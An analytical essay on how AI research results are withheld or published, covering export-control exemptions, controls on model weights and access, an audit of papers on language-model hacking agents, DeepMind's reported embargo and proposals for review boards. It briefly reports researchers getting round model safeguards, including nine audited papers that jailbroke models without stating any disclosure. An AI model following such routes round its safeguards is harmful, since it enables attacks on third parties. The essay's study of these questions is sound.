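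A published loss curve may speed up a race by convincing a rival's investors that pretraining is worth funding, but it is of almost no use to a poisoner or a fraudster. Publishing capability measurements mainly risks making companies compete harder, while publishing weights also risks misuse by anyone who downloads them. GPT-2's staged release addressed misuse but not competition, because the paper had already described the method.

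When a company lets people use a model, competitors can train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind without distillation and other ways of following closely. If American companies kept new models from the public for six extra months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. These rough estimates suggest that restricting access to a model such as Mythos Preview, though meant to prevent misuse, also withholds some of the knowledge of how to make one.

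Describing what models can do without revealing how they are built is hardest when people want to know why models are improving. METR's staff examined Anthropic's records and interviewed its researchers between August and October 2026 to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's work. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of their report posted on the website uncutnews.ch, explains that METR could publish its conclusions about the risk freely. But Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers. METR concedes that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. A loss curve can show that progress has accelerated without revealing any methods, but the evidence about whether AI caused the acceleration consists largely of details about how the company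 trains its models.

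## Who decides: authors, laboratories, reviewers and export law

AI companies themselves make most decisions about what to publish. OpenAI chose to publish its loss figures, and Anthropic decided how much of its evidence METR could print. But a government official can sometimes forbid a release, depending partly on how the law classifies the research. Export officials have therefore had to write rules about pure and applied research that are specific enough to apply to a particular paper.

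### Two ways to exempt research

Export controls apply to knowledge as well as goods. An engineer who emails instructions for making a controlled sensor to a colleague abroad has exported technology, and may need a licence. Scientists could hardly collaborate if these controls applied to everything they wrote, so American and European law both exempt some research.

*Part 734* of the US export regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, exempts "fundamental research". The term means research in science, engineering or mathematics that researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, provided they haven't accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. A 1985 presidential directive explicitly included "basic and applied research". The definition in force in August 2026 mentions neither kind, but it still covers both because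 it doesn't depend on the researcher's aim, so a study of quick-drying paint qualifies if the chemists are free to publish it.

Researchers can lose the exemption by giving up that freedom. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) in California warns that the exemption doesn't cover projects in which a sponsor must approve publication or limits the team to certain nationalities. BIS allows a few kinds of review, such as one that briefly delays publication to protect a patent. But once a laboratory decides to keep a result proprietary, the result becomes subject to the regulations. The laboratory must then check whether it needs a licence to send the result abroad, which depends on what the result is and who will receive it.

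European Union law instead exempts "basic scientific research", meaning work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods, uses the same definition, and it resembles the OECD's. Officials concede that it is hard to apply in the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), which gives non-binding guidance to universities and laboratories. They suggest two rough tests:

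- *Readiness.* Engineers rate technologies from 1 (someone has observed the basic principles) to 9 (the technology works in practice). Results from levels 1 and 2 generally count as basic research, those from levels 3 and 4 need individual judgement, and those from higher levels don't count.
- *Industry funding.* A company's money suggests that the work is not basic, especially if the company can review papers before publication or claim exclusive use of the results.

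European and American export rules also treat submitting a paper to a journal differently. The European Commission gives the example of a researcher who wants to send an American journal an article containing controlled technology for signal analysers. Her plan to publish the information doesn't exempt it, because the exemption covers only information that is already public. She has to contact her national authority, which may suggest leaving out the controlled passages or restricting access to them. Under the American rules, sending a manuscript to a journal in the hope of publication already counts as publishing it.

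The Dutch government required Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his bird flu paper to *Science*. In 2013 a Dutch court agreed with the government that the research had a practical aim and so wasn't covered by the European exemption, although a higher court later set the judgment aside on procedural grounds.

### The scaling-laws paper under both rules

Most AI papers contain no controlled technology, so they need neither exemption. To see how the exemptions differ, suppose that both governments had put methods for training large language models on their control lists before Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues finished their 2020 paper on scaling laws. The paper is mixed work because it counts as pure research on some of the criteria (motive, content, institution and distance to a use) and as applied research on others.

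| | American rule | European rule |
|---|---|---|
| What an official needs to know | Whether the researchers are free to publish | Whether the work is mainly directed at a practical aim |
| Funding from OpenAI | Matters only if it brings restrictions | Counts against the exemption |
| Plan to publish | Necessary | Not enough |
| Likely result for the paper | Exempt | Uncertain, and perhaps different for different passages |

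OpenAI let its researchers publish, so the American exemption would have covered the whole paper. If the company had kept the curves as a trade secret, they would have been subject to export control.

In Europe, the finding that loss falls smoothly with computation looks like a fundamental principle, at technology readiness level 1. The formula for dividing a computing budget has a practical aim, and the researchers had already supported it with experiments, so it might be at level 3 or 4. Since European controls apply only to the passages that contain controlled technology, an official could reasonably let the authors publish the curves and ask them to apply for a licence to publish the formula.

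The American rule is much easier to apply, because a contract is easier to check than a motive. But freedom to publish has nothing to do with how dangerous a result is. A biologist can publish a hazardous method in full without consulting BIS, but she may need a licence if she leaves it out of the paper as a precaution and sends it privately to a colleague abroad. The European rule lets an official intervene before a dangerous article appears, but it exempts pure research, whose results can be as useful to an attacker as those of applied research.

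As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act has a third kind of exemption, for AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Both pure and applied research qualify. The models that Kaplan and colleagues trained only to measure their loss would have been exempt, but a model that OpenAI sold to customers would not. The Act regulates AI systems and models rather than papers, so it gives officials no general power over what researchers write.

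### Controls on weights and access

The United States also briefly had a rule specifically about model weights. In January 2025 BIS introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to any country, with an exception for organisations based in certain allied countries. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that the requirement didn't apply to published weights, or to private models that had taken less computation to train than the most powerful published one. BIS thought no existing model was large enough to be covered.

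Under this rule, a company would have needed a licence to send its weights to one laboratory in India, but not to publish them for anyone to download. The exception for published weights made some sense, since officials can't control a file that everyone already has. It also meant that the company alone decided whether to publish, which was the most consequential decision.

The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it planned to withdraw the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A new regulation that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally withdrew it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the regulation removes the control on weights and tightens those on advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies use remotely.

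Meanwhile the Commerce Department had intervened more quickly by letter. On 12 June 2026 it required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Researchers had reportedly found a way round the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic said it couldn't exclude only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later a second letter exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls it novel to treat access to a model as an export.

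Access to Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards. The government never published the letter, and National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the *Federal Register*, where American agencies announce their rules. Officials acted fast, which is valuable when a safeguard has just failed, but outsiders couldn't examine their evidence or learn what would persuade them to lift the restriction. The research exemption did not help Anthropic, because it sold access to its models and had not published them.

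### What authors say about misuse

Unless an official intervenes, authors usually decide first. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examines how researchers handled an obviously dual-use subject in 54 papers. Each paper presented a program in which a language model carries out the steps of a computer attack, such as finding a weakness and using it to gain control of a machine. Companies hire people to attack their systems this way so they can fix the weaknesses, but a criminal could use the same program against anyone.

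Happe and Cito found 35 of the papers by searching a publication database and 19 more among papers that cited two early studies. They drew up eleven points to look for, based on the 2026 rules of security conferences and on the Menlo Report, an American guide to ethics in computer research. Happe scored every paper and discussed the difficult cases with Cito. Two language models also scored the papers, and the researchers settled any disagreements themselves.

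In 57 percent of the papers, the authors acknowledged that someone could misuse the program. In only 15 percent did they report a concrete countermeasure, which could mean any of the following:

- telling a software maker about a new flaw, or an AI company about a way round its model's safeguards
- withholding the code for security reasons, or limiting access to it
- giving defenders advice aimed specifically at attacks by language models

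The gap is smaller on more generous counts. If general advice such as "harden your systems" counts as a countermeasure, the share with one rises to 33 percent. In another count, Happe and Cito assumed that everyone who didn't release code was trying to prevent misuse, and that everyone who protected their own laboratory from the program had recognised the danger. On those assumptions, 96 percent recognised it and 70 percent acted on it.

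The last comparison changes both figures at once. Combining the generous count of countermeasures with the original count of recognition gives more countermeasures (70 percent) than recognition (57 percent). The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on how we interpret the 43 percent of papers that don't state whether their code is available. Some of those authors may have been cautious, while others may not have tidied up their code.

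In 91 percent of the audited papers, the authors described how they had kept the program from damaging their own equipment or targets, for example by running it on an isolated network. These precautions don't protect anyone else if a criminal gets the program. In nine papers, the authors reported tricking a language model into ignoring its safeguards, and none of them mentioned telling the company that made it. The audit covers only what authors wrote, so they may have told the company privately. However, a researcher who found a comparable flaw in a web browser would normally report it and say so.

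Recognising the danger also had little to do with restraint. Authors who released their code or the prompts behind it acknowledged misuse more often (70 percent) than those who didn't (44 percent), perhaps because people who publish an attack program feel obliged to discuss it. The lack of countermeasures is partly excusable because nearly all the programs used well-known attacks. Only one paper reported a new software flaw, which its authors disclosed. For the rest, general advice may have been the best available, but that doesn't explain why 69 percent offered defenders none.

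### Google DeepMind's embargo

In a company, managers can overrule the authors. The *Financial Times*, citing current and former staff, reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and researchers had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. The reported motive was to keep an advantage over competitors. One current researcher couldn't imagine the company publishing the transformer paper now. Staff also said the company was reluctant to release results that made its own Gemini models look bad. The company replied that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

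The same six-month delay could have been a safety measure, since it might give defenders time to prepare. A technique that makes a model much more capable usually appeals to both rivals and criminals. A company may also believe that the world is safer while it stays ahead, in which case it has both commercial and safety reasons to delay. Outsiders can't use the paper to judge the company's motives while the company is withholding it.

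To judge whether a company delayed a risky paper for safety or commercial reasons, outsiders have to rely on behaviour that would differ between the two motives. In an invented example, suppose they think the two motives equally likely. If a company with either motive would delay the paper nine times in ten, the delay leaves the odds even. But suppose a company with a safety motive would show the paper to outside defenders eight times in ten, and one with a commercial motive only twice in ten. The probability of a safety motive then rises to 80 percent if the company shows them the paper and falls to 20 percent if it doesn't.

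By this standard, the reported embargo looks mainly commercial. A fixed six-month period fits how quickly a competitive advantage fades better than it fits any particular threat, and the newspaper described no plan for anyone to use the time to prepare. Hiding an unflattering result about Gemini would protect Google's reputation and deprive users of a warning. However, the evidence comes from unnamed staff, some of whom may have resented the new policy for other reasons.

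Companies are entitled to trade secrets, and a commercial embargo isn't wrong in itself. It becomes a problem when a company presents it as a sacrifice for public safety, because other laboratories have less reason to believe anyone who withholds a result for a good reason.

An embargo of this kind can also change a paper's legal status, even though its contents stay the same. While managers forbid publication for competitive reasons, the researchers aren't free to publish, so any of the work under American jurisdiction is subject to export rules. The work qualifies as fundamental research again when the embargo ends.

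### What conferences require

Conference reviewers don't work for the authors' managers, and they can withhold publication, which researchers want. In 2026, six leading computer security conferences had ethics requirements and reserved the right to reject papers that didn't meet them. Happe and Cito found that some of these requirements were much more detailed than others. Two conferences, USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, require every paper to have a separate ethics section. USENIX Security also expects authors to identify who might be affected, weigh the harms and benefits, explain why they went ahead, and list either countermeasures or the risks that remain. Two others offer only a sentence or two of guidance.

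Only 37 percent of the audited papers had a separate ethics section, so most would have failed the stricter rules. This doesn't prove misconduct, since most were written before those rules applied. Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will close the gap between recognising a danger and reducing it, because authors can satisfy most of the rules by writing about the danger. An author could honestly list "criminals may use this program" as a remaining risk and publish the program anyway.

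That would still be an improvement if reviewers were willing to reject a paper whose remaining risk was too large. Happe and Cito recommend asking authors directly what they have done to prevent misuse, and to report any way around a model's safeguards to its developer.

### Three proposals for better review

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups, published six recommendations in 2021:

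1. Researchers should disclose more in their papers about the possible effects of their work.
2. They should make it normal to discuss those effects.
3. Research managers should review possible harms earlier in a project.
4. They should commend people who identify harms.
5. Conferences and journals should expect authors to address possible harms, and include this in the criteria for peer review.
6. They should set up a separate process for judging a paper's risks.

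One proposal is to create review boards for research that could contribute to a catastrophe. Universities already have ethics boards that must approve many experiments on people, but under American federal rules, those boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. An attack program tested on an isolated network usually needs no approval, even if it might endanger millions of people, because the test involves no human subjects.

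A board with responsibility for outsiders would fill that gap. It could also reduce the unilateralist's curse, because a single body would judge the same result for several laboratories. Stanford University has tried a milder version. From 2020, applicants for some of its AI grants had to describe their project's risks to society and how they would reduce them, and they received the money only after satisfying a panel. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. Of the researchers who answered a later survey, 58 percent said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. Their answers show that scientists will accept this kind of review, but not that it prevented any harm.

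Navaie proposes a procedure that a laboratory could use for a single result. A committee chooses one of four levels of disclosure:

| Level | What people outside the project receive |
|---|---|
| Public | Code, evaluation methods and overall results, plus data where the law allows |
| Public with redactions | The same material without dangerous details, with a recorded reason |
| Controlled access | Sensitive material, for approved people who agree to conditions |
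| Delayed release | An announcement now, and the material once the risk has fallen |

The committee needs at least three people: the project's leader, a safety reviewer who had no part in the project, and an outside expert on the subject. Before restricting a result, they have to write down who might misuse it and how, how likely and how serious the harm would be, whether lighter measures would work, which level of restriction they have chosen, and when they or their successors will reconsider. They then sign a public log that gives the level, the kind of material withheld and the date for reconsidering, without revealing the material. Anyone can object, and a new committee then has to review the case. At least half of its members must have taken no part in the original decision.

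DeepMind's embargo would have been much easier to judge if a log entry had recorded, for example, that a paper was on hold until October because of a specific type of fraud. Outsiders could then have checked that claim. A company with only a commercial reason would have to admit that or have named people sign a false claim about a threat.

The log could spread a hazard, since an entry would reveal that a laboratory has found something worth hiding. But a lack of publications can reveal this too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had vanished from foreign journals, guessed that the reason was secret work on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it. People already watch the leading AI companies closely enough to notice such a gap, so a log entry would reveal little more. For an obscure laboratory, the committee might need to describe the withheld material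 very vaguely or delay the entry.

### Independence, speed and the incentive to join

None of the three proposals guarantees independent judgement. The Partnership on AI leaves the early decisions to researchers and their managers, and conference reviewers may work for the authors' rivals. Stanford's panel judged other members of the same university. Navaie's committee always includes the project's leader, who wants to publish the paper or protect the company's lead. Navaie also lets a company replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the relevant knowledge is secret, so for routine research all three members could be its employees. For more important claims, such as that a method reduces catastrophic risk, Navaie requires a named outside reviewer even when the knowledge is secret.

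Conference review is especially likely to come too late, because AI researchers often post papers online before submitting them. By the time a reviewer objects, anyone interested may have a copy. Reviewing projects at the funding stage avoids this, but nobody knows the results yet. In a funding application, the Australian scientists who accidentally made a mouse virus more lethal would have described a harmless plan for controlling pests. Risky projects therefore need a second review just before release, which Navaie's committee could provide. But he sets no deadline for it, and a researcher who has waited three months for an answer while a rival prepares the same paper will be tempted to publish.

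The hardest problem is giving laboratories a reason to join. A voluntary board attracts careful laboratories, whose results were already less likely to cause trouble, and slows them down relative to careless ones. Navaie admits that a company adopting his procedure alone would put itself at a disadvantage to its competitors. He suggests that conferences could make parts of his code a condition of acceptance, that funders could set aside 5 to 10 percent of their safety budgets for teams who try to refute important claims, and that regulators and government buyers could ask for the same evidence. Stanford's experience supports using money as the incentive. Conferences have less influence over companies, which can announce a result in a blog post, as OpenAI did with its perplexity figures. All this is still a proposal. Navaie has tested whether people can score papers against his wider code,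 but no laboratory has yet tried the procedure in a controlled comparison.

American export law may discourage laboratories from joining a safety board that can veto publication. If a board only gives advice, researchers remain free to publish and keep the exemption for fundamental research. If they promise to obey a veto, they arguably lose that freedom, and private safety review isn't among the kinds of review that BIS expressly allows. The regulations do protect researchers who voluntarily submit a paper to the US government and follow its decision. BIS could extend the same protection to independent safety boards, so that laboratories could accept a board's veto without risking the exemption.
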